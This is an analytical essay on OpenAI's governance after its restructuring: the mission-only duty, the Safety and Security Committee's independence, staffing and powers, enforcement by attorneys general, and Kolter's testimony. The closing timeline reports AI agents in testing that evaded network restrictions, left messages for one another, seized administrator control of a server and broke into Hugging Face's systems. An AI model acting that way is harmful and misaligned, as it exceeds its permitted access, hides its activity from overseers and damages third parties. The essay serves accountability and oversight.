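Managers can also bring money back into the decision by arguing that losing it would harm the mission. They might tell the committee that the $500 million would have paid for safety research, or that a poorer OpenAI would lose influence to less careful rivals. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) similarly defended its changes of structure as a way to pursue the mission "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies".

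Managers can argue sincerely, and even correctly, that losing revenue harms the mission. But if every lost dollar counts as a loss to the mission, the ban on considering stockholders' interests has no effect. A sensible charter would accept lost revenue as a reason only if managers state in writing which mission-related work they would have to drop and why they couldn't fund it another way. OpenAI would often find this hard to show, given that in early 2026 it stood to raise up to $60 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Claims Journal.

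The nonprofit's own shares raise a subtler version of the problem. If the OpenAI Foundation still had the 26% stake it held when the restructuring closed, its share of a $500 million loss would be about $130 million, which it could otherwise have spent on curing diseases. The PBC's directors are not allowed to consider that loss, because the Foundation is a stockholder. But the SSC's members serve the Foundation and could argue that its grants are part of the mission. A new committee's charter should expressly rule out this argument by treating the parent's return on its shares like any other stockholder's.

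### What the mission requires

The mission-only duty is only as strict as the mission, and OpenAI's short mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The word "safely", whose removal critics have emphasized, was removed from a tax form and not from the mission itself.

US charities describe their mission each year on a public form filed with the Internal Revenue Service. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's form for 2022 gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, has the shorter wording without "safely". Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement over nine years of filings.

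The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which has legal force, already had the shorter wording. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted it from OpenAI's articles of incorporation in April 2025. Under paragraph 3 of the memorandum, the nonprofit's certificate kept the same mission through the restructuring, and the PBC adopted an identical one. The new tax form therefore matches the certificate, and its new wording did not change the directors' legal duty.

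The Claims Journal article, written by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because neither mission mentions it. This seems overstated. A dangerous AI system can hardly benefit all of humanity, and the Delaware Department of Justice's 2025 description of the mission refers to "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The removal of the phrase about financial return may matter more, because that phrase directly addressed the pressure most likely to distort a safety decision. The mission-only duty now addresses that pressure, but only for safety and security.

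The certificate's shorter wording is better for a cautious director in one respect, because it commits OpenAI to ensuring a good outcome, while the old tax form committed it to building AI. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that the company sometimes describes its mission as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), when the mission applies whether or not OpenAI builds it.

Two honest directors could still read the mission in opposite ways. One might vote to release a risky model because a less careful company will otherwise set the standards for everyone. The other might vote to stop because a race makes all the companies careless. Both would be considering only the mission, so a duty to the mission cannot ensure caution.

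The best reply is that the OpenAI Charter supplements the mission. Paragraph 4 of the memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which is separate from the certificate of incorporation and states the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. These principles cover broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and a cooperative orientation. They narrow the mission somewhat, though a director who wants to press ahead can cite technical leadership.

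OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that is about to build AGI first. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI made this promise because its leaders feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The promise is strong evidence against the view that winning is always the mission, because it shows that the mission can require the company to give up its lead, and perhaps its business.

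The promise to stop when a rival gets close to AGI is weak as a legal commitment. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be in the PBC's certificate to bind the company, and it is not there. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and describes its principles as ones the PBC "will use". These terms give the attorney general a basis for argument, but they do not order OpenAI to stop. No published term assigns anyone to decide whether a rival qualifies. Directors who did not want to stop could always find the rival insufficiently "value-aligned" or maintain that OpenAI was itself closer to AGI.

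This question could arise soon. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. That September, the Charter was still on the company's website with the promise in it, but OpenAI had given little indication of how it regarded the promise. A developer making a similar promise should name the people who decide and have them review the state of competing projects at least once a year. It should also classify the decision as a safety issue, because otherwise the PBC's directors would have to balance the promise against the value of the whole company.

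### Deciding that an issue concerns safety

The mission-only duty applies to the PBC's board only after someone has recognised an issue as one of safety or security. Managers who prefer the balancing test could present the four-week delay as a launch-timing decision, or a cheaper and less isolated test environment as a budget decision.

Many decisions involve both safety and other concerns. Not For Private Gain mentions a rumour that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, choosing that technique affected both engineering costs and safety. Lobbying is another example. A campaign against a safety law could affect the public more than any single launch, but the mission-only duty does not expressly cover lobbying, an omission that Not For Private Gain calls regrettable.

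It is also unclear whether the duty covers executives. Paragraph 8 refers to the PBC's board and to members of the SSC, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a delegate decides on launches. OpenAI could argue that an executive's decision falls outside the duty. The limits on a board probably also bind anyone to whom it delegates a decision, but a drafter can settle the point by adding officers and delegates to the rule.

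The SSC can partly address these problems by acting on a doubtful matter, which brings the matter under the strict duty. The duty covers whatever SSC members do in that role, so the PBC's board must consider only the mission when it responds to a formal request for a four-week delay, whatever managers called the issue beforehand. The committee can't do this for decisions it never hears about.

A new charter could go further and let any single committee member classify an issue as a safety issue, with doubtful cases treated as safety issues until the committee decides otherwise. The mission-only duty should also apply to directors when they classify issues. If they could consider stockholders' interests when choosing which duty applies, they would usually have a financial reason to choose the looser one.

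### How far courts defer to directors

Delaware courts generally do not second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Section 365(b) sets a similar rule by statute for balancing decisions at a PBC. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any considered decision about the four-week delay would meet this test.

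Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself make a director "interested" in a balancing decision unless it would create a conflict of interest at an ordinary company. A director with a fortune in the developer's shares could vote against the delay and still benefit from the court's deference.

A court can enforce the mission-only duty even though directors can nearly always claim that they thought a release would benefit humanity. The duty restricts the reasons directors may act on, and a court can examine those reasons without deciding whether the release was wise. If the minutes show that the board rejected a delay because the company would miss its quarterly revenue target, the directors have breached the duty even if the model turns out to be harmless.

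This makes the written record important. Not For Private Gain expressed hope in 2025 that the attorneys general would require the SSC to document its reasons at the time of each important decision, as evidence that it had considered only the mission. A committee can also keep sales forecasts out of the papers for a safety decision, so that members don't have to disregard figures they have already read. Neither step would expose directors who act on a forbidden reason and are careful about what they write down.

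Deference also protects cautious directors, and the mission-only duty is probably more useful for defending a committee that acts than for punishing one that doesn't. A stockholder who sued over the four-week delay would have to explain why the PBC's directors should have considered the $500 million when the certificate barred them from doing so. Directors who want to stop a launch can cite the same provision when investors complain.

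### Who can sue

Altman said in a 2017 interview, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". The power to enforce that accountability in court rests mostly with two state officials.

California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in the state, including nonprofits from elsewhere that do business or hold assets there. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain, both attorneys general could in principle intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove public benefit corporation directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Ending the California memorandum requires written consent from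 both OpenAI and the state's attorney general.

The attorneys general have a less direct way to enforce the duty against the PBC's directors. Paragraph 8 records that the PBC's certificate "contains" the mission-only provision. That would remain true even if the directors ignored the provision, so OpenAI could argue that it had complied with the agreement. California might then have to rely on paragraph 5 and show that the nonprofit's directors had failed the mission by leaving the PBC's directors in place.

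Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8 of the memorandum because of its safety incidents in 2026. On a strict reading, those incidents may be evidence that directors disobeyed the certificate, but they do not show a breach of the memorandum. A future agreement of this kind should include a promise that the certificate will contain the provision and that the directors will comply with it.

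Under section 367, stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the required interests only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At OpenAI, valued at more than $500 billion in early 2026, a 2% stake was worth over $10 billion. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A listing would therefore allow thousands of investors to sue, most of whom would presumably do so for more profit and less caution.

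The threshold applies to suits over balancing. A claim that directors broke the mission-only provision is arguably a different kind of suit, which a smaller stockholder could bring under the ordinary rules. An employee who owns shares and cares about the mission might sue, but few investors have a reason to object that the board gave too much weight to their financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious plaintiff because it is a large stockholder with a duty to the mission, but the overlap between its board and the company's makes such a suit unlikely.

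The public has no claim of this kind. Under section 365(b), the PBC's public benefit provisions do not by themselves give directors a duty to the people meant to benefit. People injured by a product can sue over their own injuries, but not to enforce the mission. Members of the public can also petition the officials. In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protect against conflicts of interest.

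### Musk v. Altman

It is less clear whether donors can enforce the mission, and the most prominent attempt by one did not settle the question. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued the company and its leaders for breach of charitable trust, arguing that they had taken assets given for a charitable purpose and used them to build a business. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's lawyer replied in closing arguments that the money had come without conditions, so Musk had no charitable trust to enforce.

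If Musk had won, the judge could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits and that the judge agreed with its finding on the three-year time limit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the verdict was advisory and the judge would issue a written ruling. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and that Musk would appeal.

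The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether a donor like Musk has the right to enforce that purpose. OpenAI's supporters cannot fairly cite the verdict as approval of the restructuring. The case reached a jury, which suggests that a donor's claim is not hopeless, but Musk was an unusual donor because, as a founder, he knew what the early promises were. Donors who want a say over an AI nonprofit's mission should put their conditions, and the right to enforce them, in a written gift agreement, and sue promptly if the nonprofit breaks the conditions.

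### California's suit against OpenAI

When OpenAI's restructuring closed, California Attorney General Bonta said the state had secured concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

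The suit does not appear to enforce the restructuring agreements. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, and neither claim depends on a breach of the memorandum. The opening paragraphs, which outline the case, focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public about its safeguards. They do not mention the memorandum, the SSC or the mission-only duty.

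These claims have practical advantages for the state. They apply directly to the PBC, which developed the models, whereas the nonprofit is the party that signed the memorandum. They can also lead to civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for. And the state can try to prove that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, without having to show what any director was thinking. Bonta has not given up the other route, because under paragraph 23 the memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation.

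The choice may reflect how hard the mission-only duty is to enforce, even for the official best placed to do so. To prove a breach, the state would need to see the papers and messages behind a decision. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026) reported the obstruction allegation in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* and had asked OpenAI for comment.

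If the allegation is right, whoever enforces a duty that depends on directors' reasons needs a better way to learn those reasons. The memorandum provides for regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but it does not expressly entitle the state to the SSC's minutes or written reasons. An attorney general negotiating a similar agreement should ask for both on a fixed schedule, so that the state already has the evidence if a reason to sue arises.

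## Choosing members and giving them information and staff

Directors with a strict duty to the mission can still fail it if they depend on the managers they oversee, or if nobody tells them about a problem in time. Choosing members is hard because the people who understand an AI developer best usually have some connection with it, while outsiders have to rely on what the company tells them.

Expert surveys offer little guidance on who should sit on a safety committee. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices. Most respondents supported having a permanent board committee to oversee risk management, as they supported nearly everything on the list, but the survey did not cover the committee's membership.

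### The current members of OpenAI's committee

The SSC probably has five members: Zico Kolter, who chairs it, Paul Christiano, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Seligman's membership is the least certain, because Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) places D'Angelo and Nakasone on the committee but does not mention the committee in its entry on her. However, she was one of the four members OpenAI named in September 2024, and Fortune (2025) still counted three members besides Kolter after the restructuring.

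The table lists all 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation. The last column shows business ties that Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard on the first year after the restructuring, describe as possible conflicts of interest.

| Director | On the PBC's board? | On the SSC? | Business ties that critics cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | No, observer only | Chair | None |
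| Paul Christiano | No, observer only | Yes | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer; owns part of Cerebras, a supplier |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Probably | None |
| Sam Altman | Yes | No | Stakes in Helion Energy, Cerebras and other companies that deal with OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
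| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

### Independence from management

Independent members can oppose a launch without risking their jobs, but they know less than employees do. A committee can get much of the missing knowledge by inviting staff to its meetings as non-voting participants and hearing from them part of the time without their managers present.

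The published terms protect the SSC's independence less than that of three other committees. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General keeps the SSC's chair off the PBC's board but sets no condition for the other members. Paragraph 16 requires the PBC to have audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees made up solely of independent directors, which rules out managers. OpenAI has published no such promise about the SSC. The board's unpublished 2024 consent may contain one. If it doesn't, the board could put Altman back on the SSC without breaking the memorandum.

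Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the PBC's own board decides whether a relationship is compromising. US stock exchanges also leave this decision to boards, but they add fixed tests, such as limits on payments between a director's company and the listed company. The memorandum has no such tests. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the standard the board uses and which directors it considers independent.

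A new charter should bar employees from serving on the committee and let directors who do not sit on the supervised company's board decide doubtful cases.

### Independence from the supervised company's board

OpenAI says it gave its two boards nearly the same members "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit. A dual director can hear about a planned product at a PBC meeting, and vote there to change the plan, long before the finished model reaches the SSC. Two entirely separate boards might also spend a lot of time arguing over which of them decides.

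The drawback is that directors who sit on both boards review plans they helped to approve. On safety matters, the mission-only duty applies to them on both boards, but directors who have backed a launch date will still be inclined to defend it. They would also have to act against themselves if the Foundation needed to discipline the PBC's board.

Paragraph 21 addresses the problem through annual training on the duties that dual directors owe to each board. Training is cheap and may help a director notice a conflict, but it cannot remove one. The PBC's chief compliance officer, who works for the supervised company, gives the training with outside counsel. It would be better for the nonprofit's own lawyer to give it. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.

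Paragraph 14 does more to reduce the overlap. It required that, within a year of the restructuring, "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI added Christiano to that board in September 2026, weeks before the deadline, and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this barely met the requirement.

That may be too generous. Christiano was not a director in October 2025, so if "current" means in office on the date of the memorandum, one of those directors should have given up a PBC seat. OpenAI's description of its plan supports this reading, because under the plan a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI could reply that "current" means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives.

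The choice of reading affects the balance of the board. At the restructuring, seven of the eight directors sat on both boards, and if one had transitioned, six would have remained on both. Instead, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards in July 2026, and with Christiano's arrival, nine of 11 directors now sit on both. The number of nonprofit-only directors has doubled to two, but the number of dual directors has also grown by two.

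The two nonprofit-only directors, Kolter and Christiano, cannot pass a motion of the full board by themselves. If all 11 directors vote, a motion needs six votes, so they need four of the nine dual directors to join them. They also need four to defeat a motion they oppose, because otherwise at least six dual directors could pass it. Low attendance would hardly help them, because under Delaware's default rules six directors are enough for a valid meeting and a majority of those present decides. At a meeting of six, the four dual directors could still outvote the two.

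However, Kolter or Christiano can force the board to meet by refusing to sign a unanimous written consent, and can then at least make the case in person.

The two groups are closer in number inside the SSC. If it has five members and decides by simple majority, its three dual directors can outvote Kolter and Christiano, but those two need only one dual director's vote to halt a release. If Seligman has left, the committee could split two against two. A tie would block a release if the committee has to approve it, but would let it go ahead if the committee has to vote to halt it.

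A developer setting up a similar committee should require most of its members to sit only on the parent's board. OpenAI could achieve this if one SSC member who sits on both boards gave up their PBC seat. Achieving the same majority on the full board would require four directors to give up their PBC seats.

### Technical expertise and Christiano's appointment

A committee needs someone who can tell whether a test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only AI researcher on the SSC, so the other members largely had to trust his reading of an evaluation. They have useful experience in other fields. According to Inside Philanthropy, Nakasone led the National Security Agency, D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer, and Seligman, as Sony's general counsel, managed the fallout from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures.

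Requiring expertise makes it harder to find independent members, because the field is small and many of its senior researchers have worked for the companies they would oversee. Christiano, for example, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. A former employee may still have friends at the company or own shares in it, so a committee should ask about both before appointing one.

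Christiano joined for reasons other than a belief that OpenAI is safe. He wrote that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow extremely fast. Developers currently train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, and he thinks this may lead the agents to seek power and undermine human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, calling these figures subjective beliefs.

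He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also asked the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his appointment does not prove that OpenAI's oversight works.

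The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. Even if it was, he has the same vote as any other member. He also says openly that a developer may need to slow development, among other measures, so he is less likely than most to treat a delay as a failure.

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department where he has worked on evaluating frontier models. He recuses himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government from favouritism toward OpenAI, but the government also loses his advice on evaluations, which he knows well.

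The announcement includes no recusal from SSC decisions that involve the government. If the SSC had to decide whether OpenAI could supply a modified model to the Pentagon, a member who also advises the US government might find it awkward to object. A charter should cover both roles and specify what a member may do with confidential information from the other job.

### Outside business ties

Not For Private Gain reports that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. This is stronger evidence of conflicts on the full board than on the SSC, because D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the committee. But the full board appoints the committee's members, so its conflicts matter too.

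Some ties matter much more than others. BNY buys OpenAI's products, but a delayed model would hardly change a large bank's profits. A director who owns shares in a supplier may have more at stake, because the supplier's sales depend on how fast OpenAI grows. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all had personal stakes in Cerebras.

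The scorecard also values Altman's stake in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI, at about $1.7 billion. It estimates that he has more than $2 billion in total in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and calls the pattern self-dealing. Stakes alone don't prove self-dealing, since a director can disclose an interest and stay out of the decision, but they are a good reason to keep Altman off the SSC.

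D'Angelo's case is harder. A long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's need for chips. His company Quora offers OpenAI's models through its Poe service and presumably benefits from getting new ones early. Under the mission-only duty, he may not consider either interest. Outsiders cannot judge how OpenAI handles the conflict because it has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

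OpenAI describes D'Angelo, Taylor and Ogunlesi as independent on its website, and when Vélez and Vince joined, the Foundation praised their experience of "disciplined governance". Neither statement addresses the directors' business ties. But experience is a reasonable argument for appointing them, because people who have run large companies may be better at noticing when managers present a risky plan too favourably.

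A ban on all business ties would exclude many of these people. It makes more sense to exclude only those whose interests would require them to recuse themselves from most of the committee's decisions, and to publish each recusal. If D'Angelo recused himself from a decision, the SSC would probably have two dual directors and two nonprofit-only ones, so the charter should also provide for a substitute.

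### Time, staff and the EU's Code of Practice

The SSC's members are part-time. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company, and Christiano works in government. People with good jobs elsewhere can afford to resign in protest, which makes them harder to pressure, but they cannot read all the evidence a frontier developer produces. A full-time chair could read more of it, but would depend on the fee and might come to see the managers as colleagues. It is usually better to keep the members part-time and give them full-time staff, who can repeat important tests, read incident logs and brief members on anything managers have left out.

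On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit can get such staff for free. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must supply the services and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires for its mission, including employees, models and access to advanced research. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and nobody can end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

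These terms are strong for the nonprofit but weaker for the SSC. The full board settles any dispute over resources, so the committee might have to persuade several dual directors to get a team to check the PBC's work. Employees on loan from the PBC would also return to the managers whose decisions they had examined. A charter should give the committee its own budget and let it hire and dismiss its own staff.

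Critics have found little sign that the SSC has staff of its own. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported no public evidence of any nonprofit employee dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the nonprofit had not yet appointed a chief executive. In late November, the OpenAI Foundation listed 14 open roles on its careers page, none of them for overseeing the PBC or supporting the SSC. The closest in name, a programme officer for AI model safety, is in the AI resilience programme, which makes grants.

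Vacancies are weak evidence of how the committee is staffed, since it could already have staff on loan or use an outside firm. The recruitment post *Come build the OpenAI Foundation* described the Foundation's team as "still small" and repeated its goal of investing at least $1 billion over a year. Cost is therefore no obstacle to hiring, since ten specialists at $1 million each would cost 1% of that $1 billion.

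The closest thing to a reply from OpenAI is Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This division of labour makes sense for research but not for oversight, because the SSC's job is to check whether the PBC ensures safety.

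It is harder to show that the missing staff put OpenAI in breach of the memorandum. The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the SSC proper staff and resources, but paragraph 13 requires the PBC to provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and it does not mention the committee. If the nonprofit's board never asked for oversight staff, the PBC may have complied, and the better complaint is that the board neglected its own duty of care.

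Without its own staff, the committee depends on the PBC's testers. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Committee staff who worked with the testers every week could tell the members whether a reorganisation had weakened the tests.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more explicit about resources than the memorandum. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The chapter requires oversight, which a signatory can assign to a committee of the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors how the company manages these risks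 should not also run the business activities that create them.

The code also has the board oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is useful because a committee's staff cannot repeat a test that needs a lot of it otherwise. The memorandum is stricter than the code about who may chair the committee, but under paragraph 13 the nonprofit has to know what it needs and ask for it.

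The code may not help the SSC much, because the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes. OpenAI could give that board ample resources and leave the SSC as it is, unless it also counts the SSC among the bodies responsible for systemic risk.

### Access to information

Paragraph 10 gives the SSC's chair "full observation rights" at all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the PBC's board regularly receives, plus any additional information the board gets about AI safety and security. Paragraph 10 has no exception for confidential legal advice, though companies often ask observers to leave when lawyers give it. Christiano is also an observer, but the memorandum guarantees that status only to the chair. The other members sit on the PBC's board, so everyone on the SSC can hear what the PBC's directors hear.

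But managers may not report every incident to the PBC's directors, and paragraph 10 gives the chair no right to learn about the ones they don't report. It is unclear how much the SSC knew about the 2026 incidents before they became public.

A charter should give the committee its own right to information, whether or not the board has the same right. The committee should receive complete test reports as well as summaries, and learn of any serious incident within a day. Its members and staff should be able to question any employee in private.

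Employees will speak openly only if they think it is safe. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, three safety researchers wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. The researchers denied leaking information about a new model design to the press and said they had followed the company's norms in their contacts with outside organisations.

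This is one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. But the researchers' warning is plausible either way, because employees who do not understand why three colleagues lost their jobs are likely to be careful about what they say. The letter also shows that researchers and directors had some contact, since Balesni had talked to board members about his work on joint commitments between AI companies. Such informal contact is valuable, but it can end as soon as employees think they might lose their jobs over it.

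Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also called on Altman to keep a September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. This access would help the SSC most if the evaluators reported to it directly, because managers could not then filter their findings.

A charter can also require managers to notify the committee, with reasons, before they dismiss anyone in a senior safety role. Advance notice would let the committee speak to the employee first and find out whether the dismissal was related to a safety concern. The committee should not decide who keeps a job, because that would make it part of management.

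## Checking whether OpenAI's committee uses its powers

A safety committee that does its job leaves evidence, such as releases it delayed, conditions it imposed, incidents that staff promptly reported to it, and decisions that cost the company money. OpenAI has published very little such evidence about the SSC. The best evidence that the committee acts is a short passage of sworn testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter. The hardest test of its oversight so far is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, but there is no public record of what the committee knew before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

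### What would show that a committee works

The number of launches a committee has delayed doesn't show on its own whether it uses its powers. It may have delayed none because it is idle, or because managers prepare thoroughly, expecting it to turn down a weak case. If it has delayed many, it may be strict, or it may be taking credit for holding back models that weren't ready anyway. To tell the difference, an outsider has to compare the launch date managers planned when they went to the committee with the actual date, and find out what they fixed in between.

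Conditions are more informative, because members would struggle to write a useful one without understanding the risk. If the committee tells staff to repeat a test with the model's network access cut off, somebody can later check whether they did, which isn't possible with an instruction to "continue monitoring".

For incidents, the key measure is the time between employees noticing a problem and the committee hearing about it. Members can learn from an excellent report that arrives six weeks late, but they will have had no say in the decisions made in those six weeks.

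Decisions that cost OpenAI money are the strongest evidence that the committee uses its powers, since managers will usually accept free advice even from people with no power over them. But the committee has to have caused the cost. If managers would have postponed a launch anyway, the lost revenue reflects their caution and is only weak evidence about the committee.

One page per decision would be enough to record the model, the planned date, the evidence members saw, what they required, how they voted, and when managers complied. A developer could publish the pages six months later with trade secrets removed.

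### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying a model. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

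Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the SSC is more than a formality. He was under oath and had first-hand knowledge, and OpenAI's managers could have contradicted him. OpenAI also benefited at the trial from looking well supervised, so he had no reason to play down the committee's role.

Outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's testimony is consistent with either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait for a new safeguard.

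Not For Private Gain cites the testimony when it rates OpenAI compliant with the memorandum's paragraph on halting releases. But the committee could already delay launches before the memorandum, and if both formal delays came before October 2025, they aren't evidence of how the committee has worked under that agreement.

It's also unclear whether the committee has ever given an order. Kolter said it "requested" the delays, while the memorandum lets it require them. If managers agreed each time, nobody knows yet what happens when they refuse. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they didn't much mind. If it had blocked a major launch, it would probably have met at least some resistance.

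### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a research model that the company did not plan to release was responsible for much of the activity. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The models ran as agents, so they could use software tools and work through a task in many steps, and they attacked Hugging Face to try to solve their test tasks.

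The table separates what OpenAI's staff and managers did from what outsiders know about the committee. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff or managers did | The SSC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents tried to get around network restrictions and began leaving messages for one another | No known response | Unknown |
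| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access | Unknown |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | Unknown |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found | Unknown |
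| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | OpenAI's account of these days does not name who approved the restart | Unknown |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice | Unknown |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | No known response until 19 July | Unknown |
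| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it with the attack | Staff informed Hugging Face and began containment | Unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly | The company announced a review with outside advisers | Oversight of the review |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The company set out a plan for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response | Unknown |

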